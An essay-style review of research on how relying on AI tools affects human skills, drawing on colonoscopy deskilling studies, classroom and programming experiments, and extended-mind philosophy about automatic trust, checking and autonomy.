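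Using a tool can also make people better at doing the task without it. Suppose one driver follows a route planner's spoken directions, while another studies the route on its map, drives from memory and turns the sound on only when she is lost. After a month, the second driver will probably know the city much better, although both used the same software. Psychologists call the effort of recalling things and correcting one's own mistakes a "desirable difficulty" because it often makes learning last. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that when an assistant takes over this effort, the user loses the chance to learn.

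Fan separates a person's output with the tool from the change in her unaided ability, Δ*K* = *K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>. Here *K*<sub>0</sub> is her unaided ability at the start and *K*<sub>1</sub> is that ability after a period of use, tested after a delay and on new problems. Output can rise by the same amount whether Δ*K* is positive, zero or negative, so employers who track only output cannot tell whether unaided ability has improved, stayed the same or declined.

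### Colonoscopists working without AI

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Because the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could examine how doctors performed without AI once they were using it regularly.

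"Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy" compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before polyp-detection software was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

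The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so other changes over that winter could have contributed to the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The records gave no reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, which limits any adjustment for differences between the patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also mentions seasonal variation, and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians.

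Margondai and colleagues report another objection, that other measures did not fall significantly. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but it varies so much between patients that chance could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. This suggests that any extra misses were mostly of less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas are so rare that the data cannot rule out a fall of nearly half.

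In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a fair point about AI in general, but the patients examined on days without AI relied on those skills. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

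The main counter-evidence comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
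|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software but kept almost none of that gain. Their rate of 36.3% after AI is misleadingly high because three doctors with low detection rates did few of the later examinations. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI.

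Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a habit of waiting for the software's marks would show up in Poland but could have faded in Norway. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians had little reason to lose skill because they may not have relied on the software much. It had no measurable benefit for them even while it was on, according to the study's own table. The result for this group also doesn't rule out a fall of about 5 points, and the study left out the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a decline confined to them.

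A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors also improve with experience in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. The Polish result is a reason to test doctors without the software, but it is not yet good evidence that AI makes them permanently worse.

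### Pupils and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to different tools at random. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot, either a basic version that would give answers or a tutor version instructed to give hints. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes.

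| Average mark out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Basic chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor chatbot | 65 | 32 |

These figures come from adding each chatbot's estimated effect to the average for classes without one. The basic chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks.

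Pupils most often asked the basic chatbot for the answer, which it got right only about half the time. Its errors do not appear to explain the harm, because pupils did not do detectably worse on exam problems that matched practice problems on which it tended to reason badly. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used it as a crutch. Pupils with the basic chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

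Pupils took the exam straight after practice, so the study shows that they learned less from one lesson, not that they lost mathematical ability over time. It also can't separate the effect of hints from that of correct solutions, because the tutor had both.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Average scores were 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026), so the paper's "17%" is a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

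The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing those errors. They used screen recordings to sort most of the AI group by how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
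|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and handed it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

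The seven participants who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions, and groups of two or four people are too small to prove much. All the participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish quickly, and none had a job that would require the library later. Someone who expected to use it for years might have tried harder to learn it.

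### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Other experiments have found that AI help can improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help with mathematics problems. Only the group given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group given no help, though learning did not differ significantly between the two hint groups.

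Fan reviews several newer trials. In one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores on supervised tests by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and their performance improved by nearly one standard deviation. But in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a study by Barcaui, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

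These results fit together fairly well if learning depends on how much of the thinking the learner still does. In Contractor and Reyes's trial too, the gains went mostly to people who asked for explanations, and those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Fan warns that this explanation remains unproven. Researchers have randomly assigned kinds of assistance, but none of the trials in the review assigned how much thinking people did with it. Extra effort also doesn't always help. In one semester-long trial, students whose AI feedback contained only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than students who got specific directions.

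How people use AI outside experiments therefore matters. Fan cites an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant that classed about 47% as direct requests for an output with little further engagement. Some of those students may have been checking work they had already done, and the records cannot show what anyone learned.

### Calculators and cognitive ageing

Teachers had similar fears about calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which combined 79 and 54 classroom studies. Both found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. Hembree and Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, when children are still learning the arithmetic that calculators do for them. Sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to harm basic skills.

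Benge and Scullin (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They think technology is more likely to help people stay mentally capable than to cause "digital dementia". But people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which could explain some of the association.

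The older and newer findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. An eighty-year-old can have an excellent memory and be unable to do long division. Learning to use a phone may also be good mental exercise at that age, and email does not do the user's thinking. Benge and Scullin's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a radiologist who uses AI every day can still read a scan alone.

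The calculator studies are closer to the chatbot experiments, since both concern pupils using a tool that supplies answers. But most of them tested calculators alongside ordinary teaching, so pupils still had to learn the methods. A calculator also leaves the user to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may differ because it can also compose the thought, though they call this a hypothesis with limited support. The tutor in Bastani's experiment withheld answers and did no detectable harm, so the difference may depend less on the technology than on how much of the problem it leaves to the pupil.

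### When skill loss matters

People have lost many skills without much regret. Few drivers, for example, can shoe a horse. Losing a skill to an automated system matters if the system may be unavailable when the user needs it, if she needs the skill to judge the system's output, or if she values the skill for itself.

The harm from AI being unavailable depends on how often that happens and how much worse people then perform. In colonoscopy, for example, suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points when it is on, the average that Budzyń and colleagues quote from 20 randomised trials, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. A clinic's overall detection then rises if it uses AI in more than 6/(6 + 8.1), or 43%, of its examinations. The Polish clinics used it in 53% after its introduction. But Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that AI had already weakened the unassisted doctors in those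 trials, which would exaggerate its benefit. If those doctors' detection had fallen by the full 6 points, AI would raise detection only 2.1 points above the original level, and a clinic would need to use it in more than 74% of examinations to improve overall detection.

Relying on a system can weaken the skill a person needs to judge its output. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 results a program gives a radiologist are wrong. In her first year she catches 40 of those 50 errors. After years of leaving most of the reading to the program, she catches only 10. It was reasonable to rely on the program at the start because she could correct most of its mistakes, but she has lost much of that ability by relying on it.

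A user may not notice her loss of skill, because she now catches a quarter as many errors as she used to. To her, the program seems four times as reliable, although it hasn't changed. This looks like a good reason to check less, so she gets even less practice.

This happens only if the skill fades without practice and nothing else reveals the errors she misses. A biopsy or a colleague's second reading could show her the true error rate. If the program improves enough, fewer errors may get through despite her decline, but the hospital should no longer count on her review as a safeguard.

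A beginner who uses the program from the start never develops the ability that made the experienced radiologist's reliance reasonable. This makes the debugging result in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worrying, since finding faults is the skill a programmer most needs to review AI-written code.

The value someone places on a skill for itself doesn't depend on accuracy or reliability. A translator may love searching for the right phrase, and a program that always finds a good one does not replace that. Another translator may be glad to be rid of the work, and loses nothing she cares about. (Some competence is also a condition of governing one's own life, whether or not one enjoys exercising it.)

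### Mental arithmetic, manual flying and diagnosis

Most adults can safely let their mental arithmetic decline, because they nearly always have a calculator within reach and it almost never makes a mistake. People do make mistakes when they type, but they only need to estimate the answer to catch them. Someone who multiplies 38 by 52 should expect about 2,000, so if the calculator shows 19,760, she has probably typed an extra zero. She can forget long multiplication and still check the result, as long as she learned to estimate.

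Pilots are in a worse position, because they may have to take over from the autopilot just when something has gone wrong. Researchers disagree about which of their skills suffer. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual skills. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found those skills largely intact but a decline in pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If Casner and colleagues are right, practising manual flying is not enough, because pilots need these other abilities to notice when the autopilot is wrong. Airlines can interrupt the decline by regularly testing pilots on simulated failures, but most users of AI never face such tests.

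Checking a diagnostic program mostly requires the skill that the program replaces, but some errors require more of it than others. If the software marks a harmless fold of the bowel as a growth, the doctor can check that spot, but she will find a growth it fails to mark only if she is still searching the whole bowel wall herself. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they used such software. If that habit persists, doctors will miss more of the growths the software leaves unmarked, but they will still reject its false alarms and may feel that they are checking it well.

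## Extended cognition and uncritical use

Researchers who study lost skill test people without their tools, which assumes that a person's abilities are whatever remains when the tool is gone. Some philosophers reject this assumption. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who has become very good at getting around the city with a navigation app she always uses, but who would have almost no navigation skill without it. She is a poor navigator if the app is only a tool, but if it is part of her mind, she is a good one, and testing her without it impairs the ability being tested.

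Extended cognition is the view that an outside resource can be part of a person's thinking. It matters for reliance because the best-known conditions for being part of a mind require the person to accept what the resource supplies without checking it.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the view in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head or press a button that rotates it on the screen. In future, a brain implant might do the same job. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no important difference between the implant and the button except where they are.

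They generalise this in the parity principle, which Oliveira (2025) quotes in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*. According to the principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has mild dementia and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and goes there. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides hers.

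They do not say this about every address Otto could look up. The notebook counts because it meets four conditions:

- Constant availability. Otto always carries the notebook, and he won't say that he doesn't know something until he has looked in it.
- Easy access. He can find the information when he needs it.
- Automatic endorsement. He accepts what he reads about as readily as other people accept a clear memory, usually without scrutiny.
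- Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement should be a condition, since people may hold beliefs they never consciously accepted, for instance because someone has tampered with their memory. Oliveira lists only the other three conditions as crucial, drawing on Clark's later work.

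Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine a stranger who changes "53rd" to "43rd" in Otto's notebook while he sleeps. If the other three conditions are enough for belief without past endorsement, the stranger has changed what Otto believes without touching him. If past endorsement is also required, Otto does not believe the new address, because he never accepted it. But requiring past endorsement does not protect him from acting on the false address. He can't tell which entries he once accepted, so he will walk to 43rd Street in either case.

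People with good memories can make the same mistake. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in Canada, in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the saved list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that something can be connected to a thinking process without being part of it. A violinist adjusts her bowing to the echo of the hall, but the hall does not play the violin. Likewise, Otto's notebook may influence his thinking at every step and remain outside it.

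According to Oliveira, Clark replied that nobody had claimed that a connection makes a notebook cognitive in itself. A neuron is not cognitive in itself either, and belongs to a mind only because of its role in a larger system. This answers the charge of simple confusion but leaves open which roles count. Adams and Aizawa think that cognitive processes need representations whose meaning does not come from elsewhere, whereas the ink marks in Otto's notebook mean "53rd Street" only by convention. Clark thinks a mind can combine both kinds of representation.

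Whoever is right about meaning, Clark needs some limit on what counts as part of a mind, or a person's mind would include every library she could visit. His conditions of availability, access and automatic endorsement provide that limit. He therefore can't easily give up automatic endorsement, even though it causes trouble when the resource is unreliable.

Embedded cognition is the weaker view that tools support thinking without being part of it. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, illustrates the difference with a phone that stores its owner's phone numbers. If the phone is part of her memory, losing it is equivalent to losing some of her neurons. If it only supports her memory, the loss may be disruptive and upsetting, but her mind is intact. Both views allow that she will struggle to call anyone, so an experiment on how well she copes could not show which is correct.

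### Automatic endorsement and checking

A diagnostic program that a radiologist uses every day might meet Clark's conditions for being part of her mind. It is always on her screen, its marks appear at once, and she accepts them as she accepts her own eyesight. Her acceptance helps the program meet the conditions, but it also looks very much like automation bias.

For a system to be part of a user's mind, she must accept its output automatically. But to rely appropriately on a fallible system that she cannot inspect, she must be able to withhold acceptance when an output is probably wrong. So it seems that she cannot properly check a system that is part of her mind. Margondai and colleagues draw this conclusion about language models, which often express confidence in wrong answers, and describe a well-used model as "consulted, not extended".

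The two requirements do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns what a user normally does and the other what she is able to do. On Clark's account, endorsement has to be more or less automatic, and scrutiny unusual but not impossible. Memory works like this. A man who remembers leaving his bicycle at the station believes it without question until he sees the bicycle in his hallway. His memory remains part of his mind after he doubts it. Wheeler notes that defenders of extended cognition must treat inner and outer resources even-handedly. If an occasional check disqualified a notebook, it would disqualify memory too.

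But a user who hardly ever checks a system may be unable to check it well when she needs to. On Nguyen's view, unquestioning trust is useful partly because it resists everyday doubts. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation behaved consistently missed most of the failures they could have caught. So a system could be part of a user's mind and open to checking in principle, even though she never checks it. The proposed solutions differ mainly over what should prompt her to check.

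### Bringing the tool back to attention

Wheeler starts from an old observation that skilled users stop noticing their tools. A practised carpenter attends to the nail rather than the hammer, and a blind person who uses a cane well feels the pavement through it. Some philosophers think a tool can be part of the mind only if it goes unnoticed in this way, and Wheeler accepts this for the sake of argument. This condition is different from automatic endorsement. Otto presumably notices his notebook when he takes it out to find a page, but he still believes what he reads.

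Wheeler worries about neural networks becoming unnoticed tools, because they may classify things differently from people. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures of cars, then altered some of the pictures so slightly that people saw no difference. The network classified the altered pictures as not showing cars. Developers can train a network on such pictures to correct these errors, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, because the problem may reappear elsewhere.

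Wheeler imagines a head-worn display that uses networks of this kind to classify the situations its wearer is in. If the wearer stops noticing the display, she may come to treat other people according to classifications she never chose, and find out too late to put things right. If the display is part of her mind, these classifications are her own, and others may hold her responsible for acting on them.

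Naeem and Hauser (2024) write in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?* that Wheeler would design such systems so that users keep noticing them. This escapes the dilemma by giving up extension, because a tool that its user notices would not be part of her mind. Naeem and Hauser add that in 2021 Wheeler seemed to favour a balance between unnoticed use and intrusion but did not explain how to find it.

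Making a tool noticeable does not always help people notice its mistakes. Otto's notebook could be bright red with a warning on every page, and he could still miss that a 5 has become a 4. If a route planner prompted the driver to confirm every turn, she would pay more attention to the planner and less to the road. Prompting her only about unusual detours would be more sensible, but it would miss an error that looked like an ordinary turn.

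Wheeler's proposal suits systems that people stop noticing, such as a display that projects information into their field of view, but it helps much less when people know where an answer came from but don't question it. Wheeler expects people to notice an assistant they talk to more than such a display. The participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments had to open a chatbot and read its reply, so they knew they were using it, yet they still followed most of the wrong answers they saw.

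### Being pulled out of unnoticed use

Naeem and Hauser think that people can use a system without noticing it and still use it responsibly. They imagine EarSpeak, an earpiece that names the objects in front of a blind wearer. After a year, a wearer named Saira no longer attends to the voice and is simply aware that there is a door ahead.

They argue that the danger is smaller than Wheeler fears, because people rarely stop noticing a device that keeps failing. Another wearer, Amna, has an early version that doesn't report closed doors. She keeps bumping into them and has to stay constantly attentive. But she could learn to believe the device when it names something and to conclude nothing when it is silent. Once this becomes a habit, she can stop noticing the device and still form reliable beliefs with it, because only her way of using it has to be reliable.

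The same is true of the user with 700 cases, who would do best to follow the system only on the easy ones. But Amna learns her rule by walking into doors, while a person who believes a chatbot's false account of a medieval battle may never discover the error.

Naeem and Hauser accept that some faults are too rare, subtle or random for users to learn a rule. EarSpeak might miss one table in a hundred, or call tables desks. They therefore require what they call epistemic integration, meaning that the user would become aware of the problem if her way of forming beliefs stopped being reliable. If Saira is in her kitchen and knows there is a table in front of her, but EarSpeak is silent, she notices the mismatch and turns her attention to the device, as a carpenter does to a hammer when it breaks. Until then, she does not have to think about the device.

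A user can become this sensitive by learning how the system works and when it fails. Saira can do so because she is a computer engineer with access to EarSpeak's code, but even engineers only partly understand neural networks. A user can also become sensitive through long and varied use, as her new beliefs mix with her old ones until an error seems out of place. Naeem and Hauser admit that this usually takes longer and that the user has little defence against errors in the meantime.

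In Naeem and Hauser's account, a defeater interrupts her use. A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief or for relying on its source. If a surgical program suggests cutting a vein that a cardiologist knows she must handle with great care, she has reason to think the suggestion is wrong. A flickering calculator gives its user reason to distrust the result even if she can't do the sum herself. Most people know too little about most subjects to recognise a false answer, so Naeem and Hauser want systems to fail in ways that users will notice. EarSpeak should perhaps shut down at the first sign of trouble instead of continuing with its best guess.

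This works well for a route planner. Drivers soon discover many of its errors anyway, and a planner that has lost its satellite signal can display a warning instead of continuing to estimate the car's position.

Otto would have difficulty noticing that a stranger had changed an address in his notebook. A memory of the right address would give him reason to doubt the new one, but he uses the notebook because he lacks such memories. He might notice unfamiliar handwriting if the stranger was careless. More generally, the people who most need a resource are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

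Naeem and Hauser do not expect users to detect every kind of sabotage. They rely on laws against tampering to deal with people who alter road signs to fool a car's vision system, and they would presumably say the same about altering notebooks. Otto can then hold a false belief without having been irresponsible, which is fair to him but does not stop him from going to the wrong street.

Naeem and Hauser give the example of Faiza, who asks a chatbot how deep-sea creatures get their energy. She knows that the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that they get it directly from sunlight, but she would probably accept the false answer that they eat certain rocks. The chatbot's false answers look like its true ones, so there may be nothing like a flickering display to warn her. They conclude that systems prone to many subtle errors should stay noticeable in use, which is close to Wheeler's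 proposal.

Faiza also cannot tell from her own experience whether she would notice if the chatbot became unreliable. Suppose she gets 200 answers, of which 10 are false, and she spots three. She does not know about the other seven, so as far as she can tell, she catches every error. To discover that she catches fewer than a third, she would have to look up answers that had seemed fine to her.

### Reviewing the system between uses

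Otto could ask his daughter to check the notebook with him once a month. He would still accept its entries automatically each day, because the checking would happen at another time.

Oliveira proposes a condition that could work in this way, called maintainability. It requires the human to keep evaluating the outside component and to keep control over whether to continue using it. He argues that meeting Clark's conditions at the start is not enough, because an AI system is active and can change its user's preferences. He cites research suggesting that recommender systems can shift people's taste in music even when nobody designed them to.

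Oliveira refers to constant evaluation. If this means evaluating every output, the dilemma returns, because nobody can do that and also accept outputs automatically. Periodic evaluation avoids this problem but may catch errors too late. For example, Otto's daughter would find the altered address only after his wasted trip. But a driver who compares her planner with the road signs after each update will find many faults fairly quickly.

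Reviewing an AI model takes more work. Suppose a user checks 20 of its answers every month and treats three or more errors as a warning. If the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, each review has about a 60% chance of producing a warning. If accuracy stays at 95%, about 8% of reviews will still produce a false warning, or roughly one a year. The user would have to check 240 answers a year, and the method works only for questions whose answers she can look up.

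Reliance on a system is harder to assess when the system changes what its user wants, because she will then judge it by her new preferences. A listener whose taste has moved towards what a recommender plays will think its choices are excellent. She could compare them with a list of music she loved five years ago, but her taste might have changed anyway, and she may be glad it did.

Clark himself recommends cognitive hygiene. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that incorporate non-biological resources. An earlier paper he wrote with J. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos said, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that mind-extending tools should bypass the "epistemic gatekeepers" of slow, careful attention. Cognitive hygiene is compatible with this if people take care when they choose and set up a resource, and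 not each time they use it.

People can take precautions before they rely on a tool. Otto can write in his notebook in ink and sleep with it under his pillow. A driver can check the destination and the general direction before she sets off. Someone who uses an AI model can decide to accept its recipe conversions but look up every drug dose. Rules based on subject are crude, because a model may answer one question well and fail on a similar one. But the user can make them when she has time to think, and they do not depend on her noticing an error in an answer that looks right.

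### When the system produces new content

Otto's notebook contains only what he has written in it. An entry can be false if he wrote it down wrongly, if the museum has moved, or if someone has tampered with the notebook. An AI model generates a new answer each time, and the answer can be false even when nobody has used the model incorrectly or tampered with it, so users can expect some false answers in ordinary use.

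Requiring past endorsement would exclude such answers from the user's beliefs, since she cannot have accepted them before they appeared. A model that searches a user's own notes before it answers is closer to Otto's notebook. Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, Smart and Clowes see a convergence between the extended mind and models that retrieve stored information in this way. A user who wrote the notes can check the answer against them, but she will do so only if something prompts her to.

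The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Marta Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition" for work with generative AI that lies between what a person intends internally and what she does with an ordinary extension of her mind. Suppose a woman is writing a letter of condolence and a program suggests the next sentence. She did not have that sentence in mind and had not stored it anywhere. It may be just what she wanted to say, or may replace something she would have thought of a minute later.

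Automatic acceptance matters more for the woman than for Otto. He accepted the address when he wrote it down, so he loses little by not thinking about it again. She has only one chance to decide whether the sentence says what she means, and she misses it if she accepts the sentence automatically. This matters less if she is asking the program to fix a date format.

Margondai and colleagues avoid the dilemma by dropping automatic endorsement. They prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019 for AI tools that extend what their users can do. A user can check such a tool as often as she likes. But automatic endorsement helped Clark exclude the library, so defenders of AI extenders need some other limit. Someone deciding how to use a model does not need such a limit. As Margondai and colleagues point out, the practical questions are what the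 person and the system achieve together and how working together affects the person's unaided abilities.

### What hangs on the word "part"

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Clowes and colleagues quote a strict version of this idea from Vold and Hernández-Orallo. In this version, altering an AI extender is comparable to altering a brain, so manufacturers must not update or discontinue an extender without the user's informed consent.

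Clowes and colleagues test the idea with an app that supplies facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that makes some answers wrong and fixes it without telling anyone. If the app is part of a user's mind, the manufacturer has changed her beliefs without asking her. But she wanted accurate facts, and would have more reason to complain if the manufacturer had not fixed the bug.

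This case counts against a close comparison with the brain. Surgeons need consent even for an operation that will help the patient, but few people would equate a silent correction to a basketball statistic with unrequested surgery. Defenders of the strict version can reasonably reply that the user consented to corrections in advance by choosing an app that is supposed to be accurate, but this reply does not cover every update. Clowes and colleagues also describe an upgrade that keeps all of an app's functions but changes how users reach them, which temporarily makes a practised user worse at her task.

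Asking for consent can also reduce privacy. The manufacturer would have to know how to contact each user, and would have to monitor how she used the app to find out whether it was part of her mind.

The seriousness of interference seems to depend less on whether it affects part of the person's mind than on how much the person loses, how suddenly, whether they can replace it, and whether anyone deceived them. A thief who takes a blind man's cane at a busy crossing wrongs him gravely, whether or not the cane is part of him. Someone who distracts a friend until she forgets what she meant to buy has interfered with her memory, but usually does her little harm. The stranger who alters Otto's notebook deceives him, just as he would by giving him the wrong address in the street, but altering the notebook is worse because Otto has nowhere else to look.

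In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) make an argument that likewise does not depend on whether a system is part of the user's mind. They argue that even if the system only supports her thinking, disrupting an active reasoning environment requires a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off. One of their examples is OpenAI's 2026 retirement of GPT-4o, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested, and Bye and Kuhlmann complain that others treated the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what the users had lost.

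Users can suffer a real loss even when a provider has a good reason to withdraw a model, such as harm to other people. A standard of proportion would still require the provider to give notice, let users save their work, and offer a comparable replacement if there is one. The provider would have to do more for someone who has organised years of research around a model than for someone who uses it to find rhymes. Providers can make such changes for all users at once, but people can also lose a service without the provider deciding to withdraw it. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that power cuts or cyberattacks could make the services that extend people's minds unavailable.

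Calling a system part of a user's mind can also make the user responsible for its mistakes. In another example from Clowes and colleagues, a recruitment consultant named Janet relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. The developer seems responsible if the system is only a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions are hers and she seems responsible. Anyone who hopes the extended mind will protect users from companies should be wary of this result, which could turn Janet into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

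Telakivi and colleagues offer a way to avoid this by separating whether a device is part of someone's cognition from whether it is part of her as an agent, which depends on matters such as whether she is in control or someone is manipulating her. Janet is at fault if she ignored figures that showed the bias. If the developer hid those figures and she had no other way to discover it, she has a good excuse, even if the system is part of how she thinks.

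## Autonomy and self-control under dependence

Whether Janet is to blame for the biased hiring decisions depends on whether she controlled them, and so on her autonomy, or self-government. Philosophers usually distinguish autonomy from freedom, the ability to do what one wants. A prisoner may know what he cares about but be unable to act on it, while a rich man may be free to satisfy wants that an advertiser gave him.

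The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense their own. A plausible account also has to count most adults as autonomous, because autonomy protects them from others who would overrule them for their own good, so a theory on which everyone who follows a route planner has lost their autonomy is probably wrong.

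### What makes a value one's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. Both always give in to their craving. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire about which desire should lead to action. The other addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on. When the unwilling addict takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, but the indifferent addict cannot, because he never sided with either desire.

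The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that Frankfurt was describing free will, but philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Critics asked what it means to identify with a desire. If it means admitting that one has the desire, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, a man who regrets his bad temper does not act autonomously when he shouts.

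Partly because of such objections, Gerald Dworkin, who had held a similar view, stopped requiring that an autonomous person identify with her desires. He came to think that she needs the capacity to ask whether she does. This suits reliance on machines better, since hardly anyone stops at a junction to ask whether she wants to be a person who follows a route planner. On Dworkin's later view, a user only has to be able to ask this, and to change her habits if she dislikes the answer.

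John Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, adds a condition about a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how it was forming. A woman who realises that she took up running because a friend talked her into it probably won't mind. If she learns that a shoe company was paying the friend, she may feel differently about running, though she enjoys it as much as before.

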